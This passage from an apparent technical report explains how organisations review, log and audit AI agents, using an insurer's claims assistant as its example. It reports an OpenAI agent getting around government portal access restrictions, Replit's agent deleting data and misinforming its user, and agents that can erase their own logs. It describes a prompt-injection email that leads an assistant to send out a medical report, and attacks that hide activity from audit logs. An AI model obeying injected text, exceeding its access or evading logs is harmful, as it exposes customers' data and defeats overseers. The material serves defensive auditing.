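The insurer can measure its clerks' catch rate instead of using one measured elsewhere. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an assistant's actions (the override rate) and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. IMDA also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'.

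The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Under the assumptions above, and if clerks never refused a valid request, each clerk would refuse 1.4 requests a day, or 28 in 20 working days. A clerk who refused none in that time might be approving everything unread, or the assistant might have performed unusually well that month.

Response times can reveal approvals given without a check, but they cannot confirm that a check took place. An approval after three seconds shows that nobody opened the invoice, but if it came after three minutes, the clerk may simply have been on the phone. The assessor could time a few careful checks and count how many approvals were faster than the fastest check.

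Planted test requests measure the catch rate directly because the insurer knows which requests are wrong. The software has to ensure that a planted payment never goes out even if a clerk approves it. The result also needs enough tests. With a catch rate c and n planted requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

If the clerks caught 14 of 20 planted requests, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, plus or minus 20 percentage points. With 70 of 100 caught, the margin would fall to 9 points. Planting five requests a day would produce 100 in 20 working days. The requests should vary in difficulty and arrive at different times, including late in the afternoon, when the clerks have handled more than a hundred requests.

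The assessor should also check whether the clerks see the real action or the assistant's summary of it. In a test system, the assistant can describe a payment as "refund to customer" while the tool call specifies an unrelated account. If the clerk's screen shows only the description, even a perfect reviewer would approve the payment. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the software take the details it shows the clerk from the tool call, and check again if anything changes after approval.

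To test authority, the assessor can also have a clerk press the off-switch while a colleague times how long payments continue. Another test is to submit a payment request when both clerks are away. IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default when nobody can be reached, so the payment should not go through.

### Fixed limits and automated review

Given these catch rates, an organisation may prefer to ask people for approval less often. Fixed limits, such as payment caps and lists of permitted recipients, are unaffected by reviewer fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects users only if it is configured correctly.

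Limits can also give people more time for difficult cases. If the insurer's software automatically paid invoices that matched the approved repair estimate from a registered garage, it might handle 300 of the 400 requests, leaving the clerks 9.6 minutes for each of the rest. However, a fixed limit cannot detect whether a repair took place, and a list of permitted recipients would not have stopped report.csv from reaching the auditor.

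Limits that users set themselves may achieve little. A second group in Yan's study set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action individually.

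In automated review, a second model decides whether to approve an action. In the version Anthropic described in March, this reviewer received the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the material it had read. The assistant's explanations therefore could not lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and hostile text in a document did not reach it. A quick first check flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second check decided whether to block it.

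The main advantage of automatic review is fewer interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required a person's approval. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused 7, and only 3 of the refusals ended with a question to the user.

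Automated review also performed far better than people in Anthropic's experiment, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

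Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the automated reviewers in three products on tasks such as deleting old files, where some files belonged to other people. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. Using more capable models as reviewers did not consistently improve the results.

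The two results are compatible because the tests covered different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while the actions in Yang and colleagues' tests looked ordinary and were wrong only because of whom or what they affected. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that made them wrong. A careful person without that rule might have approved them too. Once the researchers added the rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of these actions.

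Anthropic found the same weakness in its own system. The system's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

An insurer that wanted automated review would therefore have to write down what the assistant may do, such as "pay only the garage named on the open claim, up to the approved estimate". Conventional software could enforce that rule without a model. Automated review is more useful for questions that rules cannot settle, such as whether photographs of a damaged car match the repairs on the invoice.

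Neither company presents automated review as a complete replacement for people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

The insurer could use both, with the model checking every large payment before a clerk does. If the model missed 20% of wrong payments and the clerks missed 30%, and their mistakes were independent, only

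4 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.24

would pass per day, or about one every four days. The real number would probably be higher. A convincing false invoice may deceive both, and clerks may check less carefully once they know that a model has already approved the payment. Passing doubtful cases to people does not guarantee a good decision either. In a third group in Yan's study, a model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

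## Which records are needed to reconstruct an incident

When a harmful action gets past every filter, limit and approver, the organisation has to reconstruct the incident from its records. Someone investigating a wrong payment or a leaked file would start with six questions.

| Question | Record that answers it | What the claims assistant's logs hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what requested the action? | The user, schedule or other agent that started the work, and the text of the request | The text of the prompt |
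| What did the model read? | Search terms, passages, document versions and memory entries | Nothing |
| Which tool ran, and what did it do? | Tool name, arguments, result and time | The tool's name |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the decision and the exact action on the approver's screen | Nothing |
| Under whose authority did it run? | The account, its permissions at that moment and the version of the rule that allowed the action | Nothing |
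| Which model, instructions and settings were in use? | Model version, standing instructions, tool list and settings | Nothing |

A log can list every action and still lack the details needed to answer most of these questions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned, and describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. The insurer could truthfully report that it logs 100% of its assistant's tool calls and still be unable to identify any payee.

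A missing field can also make it impossible to check a rule. In Nian and colleagues' framework, a check can find that the assistant complied, that it broke the rule, or that the case is undecidable. If checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the result is always "undecidable", however many entries the log has. Checking the rule that a clerk must approve every payment above €500 requires both the amount and the approval. The claims assistant's logs contain neither, so an auditor could not use them to check this rule for any payment.

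### One identifier for every step

The insurer's application can create an identifier when a request arrives and attach it to every search, tool call, approval and result that follows. Without this identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several clerks use the assistant at once.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the records left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. In OpenClaw's transcripts, every tool call has an identifier, which also appears in the entry for its result and in a separate runtime log. If a call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

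The record also has to show what started each step. OpenClaw can hand part of a task to a second agent, whose transcript labels the incoming task as a message from the user. An investigator who reads only that transcript might blame a person for a request the assistant made. A link to the parent session prevents this mistake.

The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contained only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked normally or bypassed the check.

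*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which an investigator can retrieve the whole sequence of decisions with one identifier and use the links between records to find which ones are missing. This works only for actions that pass through the recording software, because a command the assistant ran outside it would leave no broken link.

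### What the model read

The log should record a version number or a hash along with each document's name, because somebody may have changed the document since the incident. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it stays the same unless the text changes, even by one letter. The log should also identify which passages the model received, since a search may have given it only one paragraph of a long file.

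Each memory entry needs a record of its text, its source and the session that wrote it, because false bank account details planted in March might affect a payment in May. OpenClaw's transcripts show changes the assistant made to its memory files with its own tools, but not edits somebody made to the files directly.

OpenClaw also does not store the complete input it assembled for the model. In long conversations, it replaces earlier messages with a summary. An investigator needs to know when this happened, because an instruction that still appears in the transcript may no longer have been in the model's input.

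With these records, an investigator can trace where a detail came from. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) audits saved agent runs by checking whether a value, such as an account number, appears in the user's request and which earlier outside records contain it. If a payee's account number appears in a stranger's email but not in the claim or the clerk's request, the email is the likely source. This method misses a number written out in words, and finding the number in an email does not prove that the model took it from there.

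### Permissions and settings at the time

An assistant's permissions may have changed since the incident. Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, points out in the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a policy of least privilege does not prove that an agent had least privilege at the time. The insurer could save a dated copy of the assistant's permissions, instructions, tool list and model version whenever any of them changes.

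OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, so an investigator can approximate the settings at the time of an incident from the last backup made before it. The list of tools the model could use is harder to recover. Gruber and Hilgert found it in the runtime logs, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours.

Authorisation seems to be the hardest part of an incident to reconstruct from outside. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tried to complete a standard set of evidence for three public incidents, including Replit's deleted database. The evidence was 57.1% complete after weighting, compared with 71.1% for similar invented cases, and the authorisation part could not be filled in for the real incidents. Companies may hold unpublished records, so an internal investigation could do better.

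*CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating agents in companies (Sure, 2026), lists evidence that would help reconstruct an incident, including the identity, role and delegation behind an action, the approval threshold, and the version of the policy that applied. For approvals, *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends logging whether the person approved, modified or denied the action. If a clerk changed a payment from €1,850 to €1,580, the record should contain both amounts.

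### Tamper-evident storage and retention

Investigators also need to know whether anybody has altered the records. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link between entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry depends on the one before it | An intruder who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
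| 3 | Signed: an outsider can verify the entries | An intruder who steals the signing key can forge entries |

In a hash chain, the software calculates

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

where H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 51. An intruder could recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The copy would also reveal if somebody had cut entries off the end of the log.

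The assistant's user account should be able to add entries to the audit log but not change or delete them. Even a perfect chain of entries cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded, or show that an entry was false when written.

An assistant can keep tamper-evident logs without slowing down noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. By comparison, a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

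Logs have to be kept long enough for somebody to discover the incident and stop automatic deletion, which can take months. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching government spending on medicines, found a way around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible, Services Australia, learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. By then, logs with the claims assistant's 30-day limit would have been gone for almost eight weeks. One case is not enough to set a retention period for everyone, and some organisations also have legal minimums to meet.

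### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

Many developers record an assistant's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the fields in a record, so that different monitoring products can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. (A span is the record of one operation, such as a tool call.)

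| Information | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Requested model | Required if available |
| Conversation identifier | Required when available |
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Tool call identifier | Recommended if available |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in |
| Messages, standing instructions and tool list | Opt-in |
| Search text and retrieved documents | Opt-in |

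The software records an "opt-in" field only if somebody turns it on. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* confirms that monitoring captures no prompt content or tool arguments by default, because they can contain sensitive data. The claims assistant's logs include prompts, so they hold more than this default.

Even with all recording turned on, OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions leave gaps. They call for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but not a version or hash. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an unsigned commentary, notes that there is no field for a person's approval or for whether a policy allowed a tool call. OpenTelemetry's own list of tool-call fields includes neither. Developers can add custom fields, but other products may not recognise them.

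Monitoring systems commonly keep only a sample of their records to save space. A sample is enough to measure response times, but an investigator tracing a leaked file needs the record of the session in which the leak happened, and sampling may have discarded it. An organisation that relies on OpenTelemetry for investigations should therefore turn sampling off for consequential actions.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were marked "Development" and had no official release. They now also cover memory operations, and capturing content remains opt-in. An assessor should check the entries an assistant actually produces, because a supplier's statement that it "supports OpenTelemetry" doesn't specify which fields are enabled.

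### Showing what happened, replaying it and explaining it

A good log can work well for showing what the assistant did, but less well for rerunning the incident or explaining why the model made its choice. People often expect one log to do all three.

*Showing what happened* relies on records written by software outside the model. According to *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, a tool log can establish which argument the agent submitted and the result it got back, while an accompanying explanation records only what the agent said.

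*Replaying* can mean stepping through the saved inputs and outputs, which gives the same sequence every time. It can also mean running the model again, and then the result may differ. Gruber and Hilgert kept everything they could control the same and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. They give three reasons:

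- The model selects its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls.
- The software assembles the input from memory and files that change between runs.
- Outside services return different answers at different times.

A single rerun is weak evidence, because an assistant that ignored a hostile email the second time might still have obeyed it the first time. Repeated runs are more useful. The insurer could run the saved input in a test system 20 times with the hostile email and 20 times without it. If the assistant sent the file in 14 runs with the email and in none without it, the email very probably caused the leak. This test requires the complete input and the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

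Conventional software is easier to replay because, for example, a payment limit produces the same result whenever the request and the rule are the same. Sure suggests replaying an action after permissions or policies have changed. The insurer could then see whether its new rules would have stopped the leak.

*Explaining why* the model chose an action is much harder. Some models write out reasoning before they act, but that reasoning can be unavailable or misleading. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's supplier sends, but the suppliers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries or encrypted text instead of the full, readable reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies, some by the suppliers, in which models' written reasoning often left out cues that had shaped their answers.

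Asking the assistant afterwards provides even weaker evidence, because the model generates a new answer from whatever is in its input and may have no record of the earlier computation. Replit's assistant got a much simpler question wrong when it told Lemkin that he could not restore his data.

An explanation can still give the investigator something to check. Suppose the claims assistant wrote that it had sent a report to "the customer's doctor". The investigator could compare the address in the tool call with the doctor's address on the claim. If they differed, the investigator would know that the explanation was false, but not why the model gave it.

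### The medical file on day 45

Suppose an attacker sends the insurer an email containing a hidden instruction to find a medical report and send it to an outside address. On day 0 a clerk asks the claims assistant to summarise the morning's emails. The assistant reads the email and follows the instruction, and nobody notices. On day 45 the attacker demands money for a customer's medical report but does not name the customer. The insurer's mail system keeps no copies of what the assistant sends.

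The assistant's logs from day 0 were deleted on day 30. Without them, the insurer cannot tell whose data was taken, or even whether the attacker is bluffing, and may have to treat all 3,000 medical documents as exposed.

The following table adds one record at a time, using a hypothetical session in which the assistant read three medical documents and sent one of them.

| Record added | What the insurer could establish | Medical documents to treat as exposed |
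|---|---|---|
| The same logs, kept for 180 days | A session that should only have summarised the post also sent an email | 3,000 |
| Identifiers and versions of retrieved documents | The session read three medical documents | 3 |
| Tool arguments | One report went to an unknown address | 1 |
| Tool results | The mail server accepted the email | 1 |
| Text of retrieved emails | A stranger's email contained the instruction and the address | 1 |
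| Permissions and settings | The account could open medical documents and email anyone without approval | 1 |

Recording document identifiers, which take up very little space, reduces the number of documents the most. Keeping the old logs longer would not reduce it alone, because they never contained the needed information. The last two records do not change the number, but the insurer can use them to see what to fix.

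The recorded tool arguments need to include the full text and attachments of each email. If the assistant had copied a diagnosis into the message without a name, the text would show what information had been sent, and the list of documents would help identify the customer. The insurer could also use the outside address to search every other session for emails to the same attacker.

The figure of three is correct only if data could leave only by email. If the assistant's answers could load outside images, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, the insurer would need the text of those answers too. It would also have to trust that the software recorded every search in the session.

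If an organisation did not keep records, little can replace them after an incident. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent in a team writes, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part. The organisation has to set this up before the incident. In tests with all agent names removed, the method attributed only 21% to 24% of the output to the right agent. It also cannot recover the address in a lost tool call.

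### The privacy cost of full logs

Keeping the records needed to reconstruct this incident could lead to another. If the claims assistant's logs contained every passage it retrieved, they would gradually fill with copies of medical reports. An administrator who is not allowed to open the reports could read them in the log, and an attacker who broke into the log would find the most sensitive passages already collected.

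An organisation can reduce this risk in several ways, each of which costs the investigator something.

| Option | What the log keeps | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | An identifier and fingerprint for each text | The wording, if the original has gone |
| Redaction | The text without names, diagnoses or account numbers | Often the answer to whose data left |
| Separate access | A reference to the full text in a restricted store | Time, and everything if the store or the reference fails |
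| Shorter retention for content | Full text for some months, then only identifiers and hashes | The wording in incidents discovered late |

*Hashes* work well for documents if the document store keeps old versions. They protect short values poorly, because an intruder who found the hash of a claim number could hash every possible claim number and look for the match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this as long as the secret is safe.

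Redaction depends on software that recognises sensitive text, and the software will miss some. Redaction can also remove evidence, such as the attacker's address. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code preserves more evidence, because an investigator can see that two entries concern the same person. Whoever holds the list of codes can reveal the name when necessary.

*Separate access* preserves the most evidence. The everyday log holds references to the full text, which is kept in a store with its own permissions. The insurer could require two people to open that store together. OpenTelemetry recommends this approach for live systems that produce a lot of data or handle sensitive content. However, it has not yet documented a common way to record the references, so the insurer would have to test that its own still work after a software update.

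Separate storage also lets the insurer delete medical text without losing tamper evidence. If the text itself were part of a hash chain, deleting it would break the chain. A chain that contains only a keyed hash of the text can still be verified after the insurer deletes the text from the restricted store.

For the claims assistant, the insurer would sensibly record the identifiers and versions of retrieved documents, and keep the full arguments for the emails it sends and the payments it makes in a restricted store. The insurer also needs full copies of the emails the assistant reads, since somebody might delete the originals from the mailbox. Those copies will include hostile instructions that still work on an AI assistant, so if the insurer later uses one to search its logs, that assistant should have no way to send anything out.

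## How audit records fail and how to test them

Even with all of these records turned on, the insurer could find an entry missing, because the software that writes a log can have faults. Researchers found such faults in two Microsoft products, both times by accident.

### File names missing from Copilot's records

When someone asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should name the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was generating such log entries to test a new product when he noticed that some omitted the file's name. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could cause this deliberately, just by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its summary.

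According to heise online's *AI assistant*, such a request produced an empty log entry. An administrator who only counted entries would have noticed nothing wrong. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without the log naming any of them. Korman concluded that most companies with Copilot probably had incomplete logs, because he had found the fault by chance, but he did not measure how often it happened.

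| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, describes the gap at the Black Hat security conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman discovers the fault and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed, although Microsoft's case status is still "reproducing" |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman that a full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish from 18 August |
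| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman that it does not plan to disclose the fault |
| 22 August | An independent test finds file details in the log again |

Korman learned of Bargury's earlier disclosure only later. In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Schwartz (2024) had reported Bargury's warning that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs.

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. It first told Korman that it issues these numbers when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy said otherwise. Microsoft then replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. He reports no separate reason for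 Microsoft's decision not to notify customers.

Microsoft's first reason makes sense for a flaw that lets attackers in, because customers are safe once the supplier has fixed it. It makes less sense for missing records, because customers still had something to do, such as reopening any investigation that had relied on the log.

The fault is now fixed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test on 22 August in which the author asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record included the files Copilot had used. The test covered only one request, so other wording could still cause a gap.

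For a leak from before 18 August 2025, an investigator should not treat a missing file name as evidence that nobody read the file through Copilot. Even when the log is correct, a search for ordinary file access alone would miss such a read. Korman explains that the log records it as a Copilot interaction.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

The second fault affected the records of changes to the agents themselves. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, changed the settings of a test agent and looked for the events that should have been logged according to Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of event were missing (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026).

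| Change to the agent | August and September 2025 | October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Missing | Present | Unreliable |
| Settings for logging its conversations | Missing | Present | Unreliable |
| Sharing with other users | Missing | Present | No new fault reported |
| Publishing a new version | Missing | Present | No new fault reported |

Microsoft reproduced the original fault, rated it "important" and had fixed the logging of all four events by 5 October. In November, Datadog reported that two of them were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for mid-January 2026, and Datadog then found that one of the two events appeared some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still observing the problem when it published its findings on 10 March.

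Both companies could be right if the fault occurs only in some customers' environments. A customer can find out only by testing its own.

The two unreliable events are also the ones an investigator would miss most. Datadog describes an attack by someone who has permission to edit an agent:

1. The attacker removes the sign-in requirement, so that anyone can use the agent.
2. The attacker turns off the logging of its conversations.
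3. The attacker publishes the changed agent.
4. The attacker questions the agent from outside as an anonymous visitor and copies the data it can reach.

Before the October repair, none of the first three steps would have produced an event. The fourth would have left no conversation log because of the second step, and no entry in the Microsoft 365 audit log because Copilot interactions appear there only for signed-in users. An unrecorded change to authentication or logging is more serious than an unrecorded change to an agent's name because it can hide everything that happens afterwards, not just one fact. Datadog presents this sequence as a possible attack and does not report any real case.

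Datadog originally reported a fifth missing event. Microsoft replied that logging for this event worked as intended, and it corrected its documentation. A supplier's list of events can be wrong too, so an assessor should keep a dated copy of the list used in each test.

### Logs that leave out content by design

Many logs contain only metadata, such as who used the assistant, when, and which files it opened. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot include each file's name and sensitivity label, but give only identifiers for the prompt and the answer, not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft left the text out for privacy and security. Investigators can get it through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, but this requires special permissions and several steps.

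Storing conversation text separately from the audit log is a reasonable way to separate access, provided the text still exists when somebody needs it. Microsoft lets administrators set the retention period for Copilot conversation text to zero days. The log would then contain an identifier for a conversation that nobody can read. An assessor should pick an old log entry and try to retrieve its conversation text.

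Anthropic's products have similar limits. Audit logs exported from Claude contain identifiers for chats and projects but not their titles or content, according to Anthropic. For Claude Cowork, the company's assistant for office tasks, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork exports no events until an administrator enters a destination. After that, it exports only metadata unless the organisation also turns on content capture. That setting covers sessions started in the desktop app, but not those started on the web or on a phone.

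An update can also change what a log contains. When the organisation has not set a policy, some older versions of Claude's desktop app export prompts, answers and tool inputs, then switch to exporting metadata after an update. A company that relied on this content could lose it without changing any setting.

Anthropic's Compliance API, a separate interface for auditors, returns full transcripts that include tool activity. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the coverage of these two products as a beta. This coverage excludes sessions run through other companies' cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic advises organisations to set up recording before staff get access, because they cannot recover unrecorded activity later.

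### Sessions and actions without a clear author

A log can include every action without identifying who was behind it. One cause is anonymous sessions, which an organisation may allow deliberately by publishing an agent for customers who have no account. Copilot Studio can record audit events for a conversation only if the user has a Microsoft 365 licence, and some channels are not logged at all. An organisation with a public agent therefore needs its own record of those conversations.

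Audit records can also fail to show who acted when agents share accounts or use people's identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that 43% of surveyed organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents, and 31% let agents operate under the identities of human users. If three agents share an account, the log cannot show which of them deleted a record. If an agent uses an employee's identity, the employee may be blamed for what the agent did.

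The claims assistant has its own account, which avoids both problems, but the claims database would attribute every edit to the assistant, no matter which clerk asked for it. A tester could have two clerks request similar edits and then try to tell from the records who requested which.

An attacker who steals an agent's key can leave audit entries that look as legitimate as those of the compromised procurement agent. The Australian Signals Directorate considers keys easier to steal when organisations share them among several agents or never change them.

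### Logs that an assistant can alter

An assistant with broad permissions may be able to delete the evidence of its own actions, as the agent did in the directorate's scenario when it cleared the firewall logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file with weaker protection than the logs of an ordinary operating system. A malicious tool or skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task) can overwrite this file. The paper recommends that only the software running the agent be allowed to write to the log.

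The cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A tester can check this by signing in with the assistant's account and trying to change an entry, delete one and turn logging off.

### The auditability of 13 open-source agents

Dutta and Moharir used AgentRiskBOM, their inventory format, to estimate how well the records of 13 open-source agents would support an investigation. This auditability score is separate from their risk score and runs from 0 to 100. It combines six things:

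- which activities the agent logs
- whether the logs resist tampering
- how long the logs last
- whether the developers control changes to the agent's prompts
- whether they store hashes of the tool descriptions
- whether they document where the components came from

Agents that write software had the highest average, 34.6. Retrieval agents, which answer questions from documents, had the lowest, 21.0, a poor result given that their most likely incident is a leak.

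The averages are rough because each of the three groups contains only a few of the 13 agents. They also depend on what the agents' documentation declares, so an agent with good but undocumented logs could score too low. A company that uses one of these agents can also add its own logging. A score that is too high is more dangerous. A score based on documentation would have missed the faults in Copilot Studio, where the log lacked events that Microsoft's documentation listed.

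### Testing a log with known actions

An assessor can find such gaps by performing known actions and checking what the log contains. Nian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell from a log alone whether a step never happened or the software failed to record it. A test removes this doubt because the assessor knows what happened.

1. **Write down the expected entries first.** For each action, list the fields an investigator would need. The supplier's list of events is a starting point.
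2. **Perform the actions and note the times.** Use invented files and test accounts. Include unusual cases, such as a summary without a link, a blocked email, a refused payment, an anonymous session and a change to the logging settings.
3. **Wait out the logging delay.** Datadog waited 24 hours before it treated an event as missing. A tester who looks after ten minutes may report a gap that is only a delay.
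4. **Compare the expected entries with the recorded ones.** Match them by time, account and details, because in Copilot Studio a single action can create several events. Event names can also vary. Microsoft's current name for the change to conversation logging differs slightly from the one Datadog used, so an exact search for one could miss the other.
5. **Repeat the test after updates and at regular intervals.** Suppliers can change a cloud service at any time. Datadog would have missed the new fault if it had stopped after its successful test in October.

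The test should include every type of agent in use. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) found that Microsoft's log recorded when he blocked an agent, but not when he took the same kind of action on Microsoft's prebuilt agents or on SharePoint agents.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures that suit the comparison:

action coverage = actions that appear in the log ÷ actions performed

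record fidelity = needed fields that the log contains ÷ needed fields

Suppose a tester has the claims assistant make 40 small payments to a test account. The log has an entry for every payment, so action coverage is 100%. An investigator needs the payment tool's name, the payee, the amount and the result for each payment, but the entries give only the tool's name, so record fidelity is 25%. Copilot's fault would also have lowered record fidelity more than action coverage, because the entry was there but the file's name was missing.

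An intermittent fault requires repeated tests. If the software loses 10% of entries at random, 29 test actions give a 95% chance of finding the fault, according to the formula for repeated injection attempts. Repetition is much less useful when a fault appears only in certain circumstances. A tester could have requested a thousand ordinary summaries from Copilot, each with a link, and might never have found the gap. Testing ten different situations three times each is therefore better than testing one situation 30 times.

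### Comparing the log with an outside record

Tests with known actions cover only what the tester thought of. To find gaps in real use, an organisation can compare the assistant's log with a record that somebody else keeps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. It distinguishes logging built into an agent's software from logging at the agent's boundary with other systems, for example at a gateway that all its messages pass through. A fault inside the agent's software is less likely to affect a log at the boundary.

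Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the agent's log with an outside record in both directions. Checking that every action in the outside record has an entry in the log tests whether the log is complete. Checking that every log entry matches an action in the outside record tests whether the logged actions happened.

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm that tells others a person approves every external email. The auditor first makes this precise by choosing a month, a version of the firm's policy and three records with different writers:

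- The agent's log contains the emails it sent and any confirmations in its chat window.
- The mail gateway's log contains every email that left the firm.
- The authorisation server's log contains the approvals that people gave, each for a particular recipient and attachment.

For one email, all three records agree. For a second, the agent's log shows a confirmation and the gateway's log shows a delivery, but the authorisation server's log has no approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email disproves the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation as an approval. For a third email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor cannot decide either way.

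The insurer can check the log of the claims assistant's payments against an outside record, the bank statement. Suppose the bank lists 52 payments on a day when the log shows 50 calls to the payment tool. At least two payments are missing from the log, but the insurer can't tell which ones because the log doesn't keep tool arguments. The insurer could check edits against the database's change history and retrievals against the document store's access log.

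The method works only if no relevant action can bypass the outside record. For example, a mail gateway would not have recorded the data that left Copilot through an image in the EchoLeak attack.

### Rehearsing an investigation

A log can pass all these checks and still be hard to use. The people who need it may lack permission to open it or not know which of several logs to search. A rehearsal can reveal such problems before a real incident.

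The insurer could rehearse the leak it discovered on day 45. A tester plants an invented medical report and has the claims assistant email it to an outside address that the insurer controls. After 45 days, the tester tells an investigator only that a medical report has leaked. The investigator then has to find out which report it was, where it went and who or what started the session. Because the insurer currently keeps logs for only 30 days, the investigator would find nothing. A rehearsal the day after the leak would not reveal this problem.

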